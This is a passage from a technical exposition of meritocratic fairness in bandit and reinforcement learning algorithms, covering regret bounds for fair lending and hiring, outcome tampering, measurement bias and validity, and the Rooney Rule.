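The lender can learn the list in a simple but unfair way. For each population, it starts with all d features on the list and lends to someone who has every feature on its list if it can. If nobody qualifies, it picks an applicant at random. When such an applicant repays, the lender removes every feature that this person lacks from the list. Each such repayment removes at least one feature, so there can be at most d of them per population, and the total regret is at most k²d.

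This breaks the rule because correcting the list takes time. Suppose the degree is irrelevant. Until the lender finds this out, an applicant without a degree who is certain to repay has no chance against a graduate who is equally certain to repay.

A fair lender can do exponentially worse. Suppose applicants arrive in order of how many features they have, starting with none, and each one defaults. The next applicant might still be certain to repay, because the features necessary for repayment might be exactly the ones this person has, and no earlier applicant had all of them. Or the next applicant might default too, because all d features might be necessary. Past outcomes are consistent with both possibilities for each of the 2^d − 1 combinations short of the full set. A KWIK learner must therefore return "I don't know" every time, and by the conversion above, a fair algorithm must keep holding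 lotteries.

With 20 features and two populations, the unfair lender loses at most 80 repayments. A fair lender can lose about a quarter of a repayment per round for more than 500,000 rounds if δ is small enough. This example uses a worst-case order of applicants, chosen to reveal as little as possible, and real applicants would usually be more informative. But screening people by lists of necessary conditions is common, and a lender that does so has no general guarantee that fair learning will finish in a reasonable time.

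### RidgeFair and the choice of several applicants

In their 2017 paper, Joseph and colleagues improved the result for linear functions by working with them directly. Their algorithm, RidgeFair, estimates a single list of weights β by ridge regression, a version of ordinary least squares that keeps the estimates stable when data are scarce. If X is the table of features of everyone selected so far and Y the list of their recorded outcomes, the estimate is

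β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant of at least 1. The half-width of the interval for an applicant with features x is

√( xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x ) · [ √(2d ln((1 + t/λ)/δ)) + √λ ].

The first factor is small if the lender has already selected many people with features like x, and large if it has selected few. The second grows slowly with time and makes the intervals wide enough to hold in all rounds at once.

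RidgeFair then forms chains as before. If it has m loans to give, it starts with the chain that reaches highest and accepts everyone in it, then does the same with each following chain until it comes to one with more applicants than there are loans left. It allocates the remaining loans by lottery within that chain. In the example with applicants A to D, if there were two loans, A, B and C would each have a two-thirds chance of getting one. With three loans, all three would get one without a lottery.

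For j selections per round from at most k applicants, the regret is of order dkj√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each of k populations has its own weights, as the comparison with the 2016 bound requires, the combined list has dk weights and the regret for one selection per round is of order dk²√T. With two features and ten populations, this bound becomes informative after about 40,000 rounds, compared with about eight million for the 2016 bound. If all the populations share the same weights, about 400 rounds are enough.

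The analysis is harder than for UCB because of the chains. UCB's loss in a round is at most about the width of the selected applicant's interval, and it observes that applicant's outcome, so it learns most when its possible loss is largest. RidgeFair's loss can be as large as the sum of the widths of all the intervals in the chain, but it observes only one member's outcome. Since the lottery gives each member the same chance, the expected width of the selected applicant's interval is the average width in the chain. The loss is therefore at most about k times what UCB's would be, which explains the factor k in the bound.

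A lender that may accept as many applicants as it likes can avoid lotteries. RidgeFair then accepts everyone who is chained to someone with an upper bound above zero. With high probability, it accepts every applicant with a positive expected outcome, and its only mistakes are accepting people whose expected outcome is negative. Only the lender loses out while the algorithm learns, whereas in the example with one loan a day the better applicants lost out too.

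The simulation in which UCB mistreated nearly 400 people used this setting. Joseph and colleagues also ran a fair version of the algorithm, and the number of people it passed over was consistent with the guarantee. They plotted these counts, which show the benefit of fairness, but did not plot how much it cost the lender.

In the other simulation, UCB mistreated the majority more often because minority applicants tended to have wider intervals. In RidgeFair, a wide interval links an applicant to more of the other applicants, but it cannot by itself put that applicant ahead of them.

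### When there are too many options to tell apart

RidgeFair's regret grows with the number of applicants per round, which is a drawback for an employer with thousands of applicants. Joseph and colleagues therefore also studied choosing among infinitely many options, such as all the points in a square, where each point's two coordinates are feature values.

Because quality is a weighted sum of the features, the best point of a square is always a corner. Suppose both features range from −1 to 1 and their weights are 1 and 0.01. The best corner then has a quality of 1.01 and the second-best 0.99. The gap is the difference between them, here 0.02. The algorithm FairGap picks points at random from the whole square until the intervals of the two corners that look best no longer overlap, and from then on it always picks the better one.

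If the gap is large, this happens quickly. FairGap's regret is of order ln(T) divided by the square of the gap, times constants that depend on the shape of the set. It does not depend on the number of options, so FairGap can also do better than RidgeFair when the pool is finite but large.

But every fair algorithm has high regret when the gap is small. On the square, the regret is at least of order 1 divided by the gap, again ignoring logarithms. As long as the lender does not know whether the small second weight is positive or negative, it cannot tell which of two points with the same first coordinate is better. It also cannot rank certain points along a diagonal. A series of such pairs connects any two points of the square, so the lender must give every point the same chance of being chosen.

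On a circle the gap is zero, because there are no corners and other points lie arbitrarily close to the best one. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can learn anything useful here. After any number of observations, the best point could still be anywhere on some short arc. The lender cannot rank the points on this arc, and it can extend the chain from there in small steps around the whole circle. So, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, a fair algorithm must pick uniformly at random from the whole circle in every round. Algorithms that don't have to be fair avoid this problem, because a point very close to the best is almost as good.

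Real pools of applicants are finite, so the lender could eventually tell apart any two people whose qualities differ. But the chains last longer when there are more applicants and they are more closely spaced. The circle is an extreme case of this practical problem. The rule allows no exception for differences too small to matter.

### When today's choice changes tomorrow's options

In a bandit problem, a choice affects only what the lender knows. Hiring can also change the employer's situation, for example by changing who applies next year. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule to such cases using a Markov decision process. In this model, the selector is always in one of n states, and its action in each round determines the recorded outcome and the chance of moving to each other state. For a firm, a state might describe its workforce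 and applicant pool, and an action might be to recruit from a particular population.

They define the quality of an action as its long-term value, Q*: the expected total of all the outcomes that follow if the firm acts as well as possible from then on. Each further step into the future multiplies an outcome's weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If quality were the immediate outcome, as in the bandit version, the rule would forbid a firm from accepting a less productive year to build a better pool of applicants. With the long-term definition, the best policy again satisfies the rule, and a conflict arises only while the algorithm is learning.

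The conflict is far more severe than in bandit problems. Jabbari and colleagues' example is a row of n states with two actions in each, one that moves the selector a step forward and one that sends it back to the start. Every state yields 0.5, except the last, which may yield 1. The selector cannot know whether going forward is better than going back until it has reached the last state, so until then the rule requires it to choose by coin toss. It gets there only after an unbroken run of tosses in favor of going forward. With 20 states, this takes about a million rounds on average, while an unfair algorithm could walk to the end in 19. With k actions per state, a fair algorithm needs of order kⁿ rounds.

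The two relaxations described earlier differ in how much they help. With a tolerance of α in the chances of selection, the time needed is still exponential, of order (k/(1 + kα))ⁿ for k actions and n states, because the selector can favor going forward only slightly and must do so many times in a row. With two actions, 20 states and an α of 0.1, this expression is about 27,000.

The other relaxation allows a tolerance of α in quality, which here means long-term value. For this version, Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm, Fair-E³, whose learning time is polynomial in the number of states. In a state where it does not yet have reliable estimates, it takes random sequences of actions to estimate each action's value. Once the estimates are reliable, it removes the actions that are more than α worse than the best and plans only with the rest, whether exploring or exploiting.

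The time still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future rounds that matter, and Jabbari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. The bound is also far from practical because it divides by (1 − γ)¹², which multiplies the time by a trillion when the discount factor γ is 0.9, although they did not try to optimize it. It is useful because it shows that a tolerance in quality removes the exponential dependence on the number of states, while a tolerance in chances does not.

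They started from an old algorithm because newer, faster ones rely on optimism under uncertainty. They write that fairness generally requires "uniformity in the face of uncertainty".

They also point out that the rule permits a one-sided treatment they call "conditional discrimination". A firm could choose applicants from group A whenever they are better, and hold a lottery whenever applicants from group B are better. The firm never favors a worse applicant, but only group A ever benefits from being better.

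Another open question in their paper concerns fairness across time. The rule compares only options available in the same round, so it allows a strong applicant in the first year to face a lottery that an identical applicant in the tenth year will not. It is unclear whether a guarantee could cover both years without a large loss in performance.

### Lower costs when near-ties are rare

The results so far account for the worst possible sequence of applicants. Zhang and Wang show that fairness can reduce performance much less under more favorable conditions. In their model, a platform chooses among a fixed set of creators for viewers who arrive at random from an unchanging population. Two further conditions make learning easier. First, near-ties are rare, meaning that the share of viewers for whom two creators differ by less than some small amount is at most proportional to that amount. Second,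 each creator is clearly the best for some share of viewers, so the platform keeps getting useful data on every creator.

Their algorithm for linear functions begins with a short phase of lotteries, whose length is proportional to ln T. It uses the results to make a first estimate and exclude creators who are clearly worse for the current viewer. It then compares the remaining creators using all the data so far, and links any two whose estimates differ by less than a threshold proportional to √(ln T / t). Finally, it holds a lottery among the creator with the highest estimate and all those linked to that creator, directly or through others.

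The regret is of order ln² T, compared with ln T for the best algorithms without a fairness rule. A rough calculation shows why. In round t, the platform has to hold a lottery if the difference between two creators is below about √(ln T / t). The share of viewers for whom the difference is that small is also about √(ln T / t), and so is the loss for each of them. The expected loss in the round is therefore about ln T / t, which adds up to order ln² T over T rounds. An algorithm without the rule can pick the creator with the higher estimated quality, which is the wrong choice only for differences below about √(1/t). Its expected loss per round is therefore about 1/t, which adds up to order ln T.

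Zhang and Wang prove that no algorithm can avoid the additional factor if it keeps the chance of ever breaking the rule at about 1/T. For a million rounds, ln² T is about 190 and √T is 1,000, before constants. Their bound improves on the earlier ones because it grows more slowly with T and its guarantee covers every possible viewer, not just those who arrive. But it does not replace the earlier bounds, which hold for any sequence of applicants, including one with many near-ties.

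They obtain a similar result for smooth functions that need not be linear. When near-ties are not too rare relative to the number of features, fairness raises the best achievable regret by at most logarithmic factors. With only two creators, an existing algorithm satisfies the rule unchanged, because once it has ruled one out, there is nothing left to rank.

In simulations with ten creators, ten features and 5,000 rounds, the fair algorithm made far fewer unfair decisions than UCB and two other standard algorithms, and its regret was on the same scale as theirs. A test with data on 6,497 wines, which a platform assigned to three imaginary agents, gave similar results.

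### Tampered outcomes

An algorithm that uses recorded outcomes as evidence of merit gives people a reason to falsify those outcomes. Sellers can buy good ratings for themselves or post bad ones for their competitors. Zhang and Wang study an attacker who knows everyone's quality, sees each choice, and can then alter the recorded outcome, as long as the alterations total at most a budget C over all rounds.

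They find that an attack budget that grows only as a power of ln T is enough to make their own fair algorithms unfair in a constant share of all rounds. For smooth functions, this can happen while the platform's overall regret stays at the same order as before. The attacker picks two creators who are equally good for some viewers and falsifies a few early outcomes so that one of them looks worse. The algorithm then drops that creator for those viewers, and the platform loses nothing because the other creator is just as good for them. An attacker can also use a budget of this size to make the algorithm favor creators who really are worse, in which case regret grows in proportion to T.

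To protect the linear algorithm, Zhang and Wang lengthen the opening phase of lotteries by a number of rounds proportional to C and raise the threshold for linking two creators by an amount proportional to C/t. The rule then holds with high probability despite the attack. The regret is of order ln² T + C, which no fair algorithm can improve on. In one simulation, an attacker with a budget of 200 targeted five of ten creators over 10,000 rounds. The protected algorithm had much lower regret and made far fewer unfair decisions than the unprotected algorithms, including the one designed to be fair.

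The platform has to know the budget, or an upper limit on it, in advance, and the protection is useful only if C is small compared with T. If the recorded outcomes of some creators were too low by a fixed amount in every round, the total error would grow in proportion to T, and the opening lotteries could last for the entire run.

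## What the rule assumes about quality

Recorded outcomes can be wrong even if nobody tampers with them. A supervisor may rate some people too low, or an employer may log a number that has little to do with the job. Whether the rule then protects the better applicant depends on what "better" means, and Joseph and colleagues describe this differently in their two papers. In 2016, they write that an arm's quality "is clear: its expected reward", while in 2017 they write that their definition assumes "an accurate mapping from features to true quality".

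The 2016 sentence defines quality. If an employer logs sales, an applicant's quality is the sales the employer can expect from someone with that application. The 2017 sentence is instead a claim that can be false, because it refers to true quality, or how well suited an applicant really is. For nearly any set of applicants, there is some function from features to expected sales, since it only has to give the average for each kind of application. The measurement assumption is the stronger claim that the recorded outcome and the features together give an accurate account of true quality.

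### What the algorithm does not need to know

The lender in the model never observes anyone's quality. It sees features and, for the people it funds, single outcomes. These outcomes can mislead, because an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying still defaults one time in five. The model requires only a fixed relation between features and expected outcomes that the algorithm can learn. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, criticize the framework's assumption about quality but also overstate it, reading the framework as treating quality as something the selector can observe directly and without error.

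Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, takes the rule to mean that predicted probabilities should match the true but unknown ones. But the rule sets no condition on predictions. A lottery among all applicants satisfies it without predicting anything, and an algorithm whose estimates were all too high by the same amount could satisfy it too. Binns is right that this approach needs strong assumptions about how features relate to the truth, at least if the algorithm is to do better than a lottery.

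Aaron Roth, who co-wrote both papers, makes much the same point in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018). He and Chouldechova write that before the rule can be useful, it seems to require "strong assumptions on the functional form" of the relationship. They consider it unclear whether individual definitions of fairness will ever be practical.

### Five claims in one assumption

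The measurement assumption combines five claims, and each can be false on its own. Suppose a software company hires people for its telephone help desk. It has an application from each candidate, and a year after hiring someone, it records one number for that person's work.

**All applicants fit on one scale.** In the model, quality is a single number. Suppose Ana is better at calming angry callers and Ben is better at finding faults. The company can combine these skills into one number by choosing weights, but managers could reasonably disagree about the weights, which determine who counts as better. Jacobs and Wallach call quality an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it.

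Declaring Ana and Ben equal does not solve the problem. If they were equal, a short course that made Ana slightly better at finding faults would put her ahead, and the rule would let the company give her the job for certain. It seems more natural to say that the comparison would still be unclear after the course. The rule has no category for such pairs, because two numbers are always equal or unequal.

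The rule assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one to measure. Suppose the company measures quality by how many calls each person closes per day. The count is exact, but people can close more calls by rushing the callers. The model then rates candidates who are likely to rush as high quality, and the rule forbids the company to favor a more careful candidate who would close fewer calls. Years of data would not correct this mistake, because they would only improve the company's estimate of who closes the most calls.

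**The features contain what matters.** Suppose the application form shows a two-year gap in employment but not the reason for it. Half of the candidates with a gap were caring for a relative and would handle 80 percent of calls well. The other half lost their jobs through poor work and would handle 40 percent well. Every candidate with a gap then has a quality of 0.6, the average of the two groups. The rule requires that a candidate without a gap whose quality is 0.7 have at least as good a chance of being selected as any of them, including those who would handle 80 percent of calls well.

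Binns observes that even a model that meets an individual standard generalizes about people who share the same features, and concludes that such individual fairness is a special case of group fairness. The group here is everyone with the same application, and its quality depends on who belongs to it. If a recession puts many good workers out of a job, the figure of 0.6 will rise, even though no candidate has changed.

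**The algorithm can represent the true quality function.** In the 2017 model, quality is a weighted sum of features. Suppose that candidates with no experience have a quality of 0.5, those with five years have 0.8, and those with twenty years have 0.5 because they soon get bored. If experience is the only feature, a positive weight ranks the candidate with twenty years highest, a negative weight ranks the one with no experience highest, and a weight of zero ranks all three equally. RidgeFair's confidence intervals are valid only if some set of weights is correct. No weight is correct here, so the intervals could narrow around the wrong values and produce an unfair ranking.

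The company could solve this by adding the square of the years as another feature, if it thought to. A richer class of functions is more likely to contain the true one but takes longer to learn. For the lists of necessary conditions described earlier, fair learning can take exponentially long.

The function also has to stay the same from round to round. Andrus and Gilbert (2019), in *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement*, quote Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator influences decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Once candidates hear that the company values a certain certificate, more of them will get it just to be hired, and it will predict job performance less well.

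**Errors in the outcome average out equally for everyone.** Now suppose that the company replaces the count with supervisors' ratings of recorded calls. Some ratings will be too harsh and others too lenient. Write q for a candidate's true quality and b for the average error in the ratings of people from the candidate's group. The expected rating is then

q + b.

If every group's ratings are off by the same amount b, such as half a point too low, the ranking is still correct. But if supervisors deduct half a point for a foreign accent, candidates with an accent will rank below equally good candidates without one, however many ratings the company collects. A gap between recorded outcome and true quality that differs between groups is called an outcome bias.

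Jacobs and Wallach use height to illustrate the difference between random error and bias. The average of many readings from an unbiased ruler approaches a person's true height. But in a study they cite, men on dating websites exaggerated their height more often and by more than women did, so averaging the reports would not remove the error.

### One function for each population, or one for all

The 2016 model can correct for some differences between groups, because it lets each population have its own function from features to expected outcomes. Suppose tutoring adds 100 points to an applicant's test score but doesn't improve performance in college. A tutored applicant with 1300 points is then as good as an untutored one with 1200, and a college that learns a separate function for each population will discover this.

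Separate functions correct for misleading features but not for misleading outcomes. If the help desk learned a separate function for candidates with an accent, it would learn the supervisors' half-point deduction and treat it as lower quality. A single function that ignored accents would do better here, as long as other features did not reveal the accent, because it would predict the same rating for two candidates with the same experience and test score.

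The right choice depends on where the error is, and the selector's records may not show this. Suppose that students from one population get lower college grades than other students with the same test scores. The college should use separate functions if tutoring raised these students' scores, but not if their teachers grade them unfairly, and the records could be identical in both cases.

The 2017 model uses one list of weights for everyone. Joseph and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the algorithm can be fair to every possible group without knowing who belongs to which. But the same weights must then be correct for everyone. If the test score is the only feature and a higher score predicts better performance, the college has to rank a tutored applicant with 1300 above an untutored one with 1250, even though the untutored applicant is better, since 1250 without a tutor is equivalent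 to 1350 with one.

Chouldechova and Roth use tutoring as an example to explain whom such errors affect most. An algorithm that minimizes total error but cannot fit both populations will fit the majority better because there are more of them. Suppose that 90 percent of applicants have tutors and that the two populations are equally able. A line fitted to all applicants will overestimate the average tutored applicant by about 10 points and underestimate the average untutored one by nearly 90.

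The college can restore separate functions by using the longer list of weights described earlier, but it then learns more slowly. The law may also prohibit this approach. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) notes that many people object to using group membership in decisions and that the law sometimes forbids it.

A more informative feature can sometimes replace group membership. Andrus and Gilbert give the example of a 3 out of 5 on an Advanced Placement exam, a college-level exam that American students take in high school. The score may mean a bare pass for a student at a prestigious private school, but it may be a sign of great motivation in a student at a school with few resources. They suggest that a college could weight exam scores by the ranking of the applicant's school.

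### Construct space, observed space and decision space

Friedler and colleagues offer a general way to describe these gaps between people and data. They divide a selection process into three spaces:

- The construct space contains what the selector would like to base the decision on, such as an applicant's intelligence or grit.
- The observed space contains what the selector has to use instead, such as the score on an IQ test or a questionnaire about grit.
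- The decision space contains the results, such as admission or rejection, or a prediction of how well the applicant will do.

Each space has a distance between any two people. In the construct space, this distance correctly reflects how similar they are for the task, but nobody can observe that distance. Friedler and colleagues call a process fair if people who are close in the construct space receive close decisions. This is a version of Dwork and colleagues' standard.

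An algorithm has access only to the observed space, so it must rely on an assumption about the construct space. Friedler and colleagues state two possible axioms. Under **"What you see is what you get"**, the distance between any two people is almost the same in both spaces. Under **"We're all equal"**, all groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space, although individuals within a group may differ greatly.

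People who hold the second axiom often believe in what Friedler and colleagues call structural bias, in which observation distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. Friedler and colleagues cite, as an example, research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, work differently for African-American students. But the two beliefs are separate, because two groups could really differ and a biased test could exaggerate the difference.

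The paper proves three theorems, and none of them shows that biased data make fairness impossible.

- Under "what you see is what you get", an algorithm that treats people similarly when they look similar is fair. If observation changes distances by at most δ and the algorithm changes them by at most δ′, two people at a true distance of ε receive decisions at most ε + δ + δ′ apart.
- If the only decisions are yes and no, and the algorithm gives each of them to someone, it cannot be fair in this sense. Somewhere two nearly identical people must fall on opposite sides of the line, provided that there are no large gaps between applicants. This is true even with perfect data.
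- Under "we're all equal", an algorithm that gives all groups similar decisions is non-discriminatory, meaning that the process as a whole does not distort the distances between groups much more than those within them. This holds however distorted the observations are, because it assumes that the groups were alike to begin with.

The theorem about yes-or-no decisions does not apply to meritocratic fairness, which lets an applicant with a quality of 0.801 be chosen with certainty over one with 0.800.

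Friedler and colleagues say that no mechanism can guarantee fairness if the process contains structural bias, but they argue for this informally and do not prove it. The basic idea is sound, because an algorithm cannot tell a weak applicant from a strong one if they look the same in the data. But a selector that knows exactly how the data are distorted may be able to undo the distortion, as a college could by subtracting 100 points from tutored applicants' scores. Chouldechova and Roth add that a selector without this knowledge has to make judgments about what unbiased data would look like. A lottery among all applicants satisfies the rule of Joseph and colleagues however bad the data are. In their 2017 paper, Joseph and colleagues cite Friedler and colleagues only as evidence that fairness based on corrupted data is "quite difficult".

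Friedler and colleagues classify the 2016 rule under "what you see is what you get", but call it a bridge to the other view because it allows a different function for each group. As the accent example shows, separate functions help only with errors in the features. The axiom tolerates small errors, but the rule makes no exception for near-ties, so even a small error matters if it reverses the order of applicants at 0.800 and 0.801. On the other hand, the rule depends only on the order of applicants. A rating scale that squeezed all good candidates into the top tenth would distort the distances between them, but it would do no harm if it kept the candidates in the right order.

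### Unequal lives and unequal measurements

"We're all equal" can also mean that groups differ, but the selector should treat them as equal because the differences come from circumstances beyond people's control. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2021) that the framework should separate these two meanings. They add a space for the potential people are born with, and distinguish life's bias, which affects how far people realize that potential, from measurement bias, which affects how accurately a selector observes their realized abilities.

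In one hiring example, all groups have the same average potential to become good salespeople. But one group has less money, so its members are more likely to take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships, and they have fewer skills when they apply. An accurate measurement would record this difference in skills.

In an example from Binns, women appear less likely than men to repay loans. One possible reason is that lenders let men delay their payments more often. Women's credit histories then make them look worse than equally reliable men, and the measurement assumption fails. Another possible reason is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case, the histories may be accurate, so the assumption may hold.

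Meritocratic fairness concerns the abilities people have when they apply, so measurement bias counts against the assumption that quality is accurately measured, but life's bias (injustice that affected how those abilities developed) does not. Whether a selector should also compensate for life's bias is a moral question that better measurement cannot settle.

### How to check a measure

To find out whether its ratings reflect true quality, the help desk could use the social science methods that Jacobs and Wallach recommend. Social scientists call something they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a construct, and they check whether a measure of it is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach mention a model that used students' test scores to rate teachers, under which a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience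 scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, and the table shows how each applies to the help desk's ratings.

| Aspect of validity | Question about the ratings |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible to people who know the job? |
| Content | Do they cover everything that makes someone good at the job, and nothing else? |
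| Convergent | Do they agree with other measures already known to be sound? |
| Discriminant | Do they vary with things that should not matter, such as accent? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts, such as whether callers ring back with the same problem? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support well-founded expectations, such as that people improve with training? |
| Consequential | What happens to staff, callers and candidates if the company relies on them? |

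Predictive validity is different from the usual test in machine learning, which is how well a model predicts new data of the same kind. Low regret doesn't establish predictive validity either, because it shows that the algorithm finds candidates who go on to get high ratings, but not that those ratings accurately measure quality.

The company can detect a function of the wrong form from its own records, because the predictions will be wrong in a pattern, such as being too low for everyone with five years of experience. Errors in the ratings themselves leave no such pattern, so the company needs other information to find them. For example, it could ask a second supervisor to rate written transcripts of the same calls, which would conceal the accents.

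An example from health care shows why outside information matters. American hospitals wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and many estimated need with models that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Jacobs and Wallach describe an analysis of one such model, which found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients with the same needs. Only 18 percent of the patients the model selected were Black. The analysts could detect the problem because they had health data that the model did not use. If they had only compared the model with another one based on costs, the two might have agreed closely and falsely suggested that the model measured need well.

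### A conditional guarantee

Joseph and colleagues guarantee that if an accurate mapping exists, the algorithm will, with high probability, never favor a less qualified applicant while learning or using it. They do not claim that the measurement assumption holds for any real employer or lender, and in 2017 they say explicitly that their definition does not promise to correct for inaccurate or biased data. The guarantee is still useful because exploration by an algorithm such as UCB can mistreat people even when the outcomes are sound.

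Other standards of fairness also depend on conditions. The standard that Dwork and colleagues propose requires an accurate measure of similarity between people. Hardt and colleagues define equality of opportunity by comparing people who would repay a loan, and the lender has to identify those people from the same kind of records.

Joseph and colleagues' other defense, that the rule is a minimal condition of fairness, works only if quality is measured accurately. Suppose that supervisors rate people with an accent half a point too low. A candidate with an accent has an expected rating of 3.8 but a true quality of 4.3, while a candidate without one has 4.0 for both. If the company applies the rule to the recorded ratings, the rule forbids it from giving the better candidate the higher chance of selection. To treat her fairly, the company would have to correct the ratings first or break the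 rule.

The results on how much fairness slows learning do not depend on whether quality is measured accurately. They concern how quickly an algorithm can learn expected recorded outcomes, whatever those outcomes represent. A company that records the number of closed calls must hold as many lotteries as one that records a better measure with the same statistical properties, even if the lotteries do nothing to protect its best candidates.

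## What the guarantee is worth when quality is mismeasured

Suppose a lender uses FairBandits to choose each day between one applicant from group A and one from group B. Within a month of the due date, 65 percent of A's applicants and 70 percent of B's would repay. The lender gives A's borrowers that extra month but records a default whenever a borrower from B pays late, so B's recorded repayment rate is only 60 percent. This outcome bias of 0.10 makes B's applicants look less likely to repay than A's, when they are actually more likely to.

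At first the two confidence intervals overlap, so the lender tosses a coin and B's applicant has a 50 percent chance of getting the loan. The recorded rates differ by 0.05, as they did for salaried and self-employed applicants, so under the same assumptions the intervals separate after about 43,400 days, and A's applicant gets every loan from then on.

| | First 43,400 days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
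| B's chance of the loan | 50% | 0% |
| Does the lender obey the rule for recorded outcomes? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it obey the rule for true quality? | Yes | No |
| Regret per day, by the lender's records | 0.025 | 0 |
| True repayments lost per day | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The coin toss is fair even by true quality, because the rule only forbids giving the better applicant the lower chance. The algorithm starts breaking the rule once it has learned enough to act on the biased records, and it then breaks it every day. Over 100,000 days, the lender loses about 3,900 repayments compared with always lending to B, while a lender that always tossed a coin would lose 2,500. Yet the first lender's regret, calculated from its own records, stopped growing long before the end of that period.

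A larger bias shuts B out sooner. If the lender recorded B's repayment rate as 50 percent, the intervals would separate after about 4,000 days.

The ranking is wrong whenever B's true advantage is smaller than the bias. If the advantage is larger, the lender eventually ranks B correctly, but the bias delays this. If B's applicants were better by 0.12, the recorded gap would be 0.02, and the lender would need about 311,000 days to find out that they were better, compared with about 6,500 days with accurate records.

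### Misleading scores and separate functions

Now give each applicant a credit score, on a scale where an accurate score equals the true probability of repayment. As in the tutoring example, the lender can learn one function for everybody or a separate one for each group. Suppose that B's scores are too low by c and B's recorded outcomes are too low by b. Borrowers from B with a score of s then have a true quality of s + c, but their average recorded outcome is

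s + c − b.

A separate function fitted for B therefore adds c − b to the score, but the right correction is c. The two are equal only if b is zero.

The table compares an applicant from B whose true quality is 0.70 with an applicant from A whose true quality, score and expected recorded outcome are all 0.65.

| What is 0.10 too low for B? | B's score | B's expected recorded outcome | Ranked first by separate functions | Ranked first by one function |
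|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.60 | 0.70 | B (correct) | A |
| Outcomes only | 0.70 | 0.60 | A | B (correct) |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | A | A |

The last row is the most troublesome. The two errors match, so B's scores predict B's recorded outcomes perfectly, just as A's do. An auditor who checked whether the score predicted repayment equally well in both groups would find nothing wrong, even though neither kind of function would put the better applicant first.

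Even with accurate outcomes, a separate function corrects only the error that members of the group share. Suppose that half of B's applicants have scores that are 0.20 too low and the other half's scores are accurate. Unless another feature distinguishes the two halves, the function learns to add 0.10 to everyone's score, which leaves the first half underrated by 0.10 and the other half overrated by the same amount.

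### Scores that are noisier for one group

A selector can also treat strong applicants from one group worse even when its records are unbiased. Suppose true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1. An employer sees a test score, which is true quality plus random error. The error has a variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B, perhaps because the employer has less experience with the schools that B's applicants attended.

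The best estimate of quality shrinks each score toward the average, and it shrinks noisier scores more:

estimate = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The multiplier is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. If the employer accepts everyone with an estimate of at least 1, applicants from A need a score of 1.25 and applicants from B need a score of 2. About 13 percent of A and 8 percent of B pass, although 16 percent of each group have a true quality above 1. The next table shows the chance that an applicant of a given true quality passes.

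| True quality | Chance in group A | Chance in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 31% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 93% | 50% |

An applicant from B with a true quality of 2 has a lower chance of being selected than an applicant from A with a true quality of 1.5. The rule would forbid this if it referred to true quality.

But Joseph and colleagues define an applicant's quality as the expected recorded outcome given the features. That expected outcome is 0.9 for someone from B with a score of 1.8, and 1.04 for someone from A with a score of 1.3. The employer's records will confirm both figures, however long it collects them. The policy is therefore fair under the rule. The rule protects the average person with a given application, and applications from B are less informative about the people who sent them.

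What the rule requires also depends on whether the application form asks about group membership. If it doesn't, everyone with the same score has the same quality by definition, and the employer must rank applicants by raw score. That favors B among high scorers, because B's noisier test produces more extreme scores. If the groups are equally large and the employer takes the top 10 percent, ranking by raw score selects 7.4 percent of A and 12.6 percent of B. If the form does ask, the employer must rank by best estimate, which selects 12.6 percent of A and 7.4 percent of B. Policies that favor opposite groups can therefore both satisfy the rule, even with the same applicants and the same test results.

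### Quotas that raise true quality

People usually defend quotas as a sacrifice of some quality for better representation. When the selector misjudges quality, a quota can improve both.

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) analyzes the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002. The rule required teams looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Supporters say it gets strong candidates past biased judges. Critics worry that an all-majority shortlist may contain the best people, in which case the rule replaces one of them with someone weaker.

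In the model, there are α minority candidates for every majority candidate, and quality has the same distribution in both groups. It follows a power law, as lifetime citations roughly do, so that a few people are far better than the rest:

P(quality ≥ t) = t^−(1+δ), for t ≥ 1.

The smaller δ is, the more the best candidates stand out. A committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides the quality of minority candidates by a bias factor β. The k candidates it rates highest become finalists. If all the finalists are from the majority, the Rooney Rule replaces the lowest-ranked one with the highest-ranked minority candidate.

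The simplest case has two finalists and unlimited bias, so that without the quota the committee never picks anyone from the minority. Write z* for the expected quality of the best majority candidate. In a large pool, the second-best majority candidate has an expected quality of z*·δ/(1+δ), and the best minority candidate has one of z*·α^(1/(1+δ)). The quota therefore raises expected quality exactly when

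α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ).

There must be more than one minority candidate for every four majority candidates when δ = 1, but one for every 14 is enough when δ = 0.1. The top few candidates are then so far ahead that the best person in a small group can easily be better than the second-best in a large one.

The exact condition is more complicated when bias is limited, but if the quota helps at one level of bias, it also helps at every higher level. For δ = 1 and two finalists, the formula gives the following thresholds for the bias at which the quota begins to help.

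| Minority candidates per majority candidate | The quota raises expected quality if β is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 or fewer | never |

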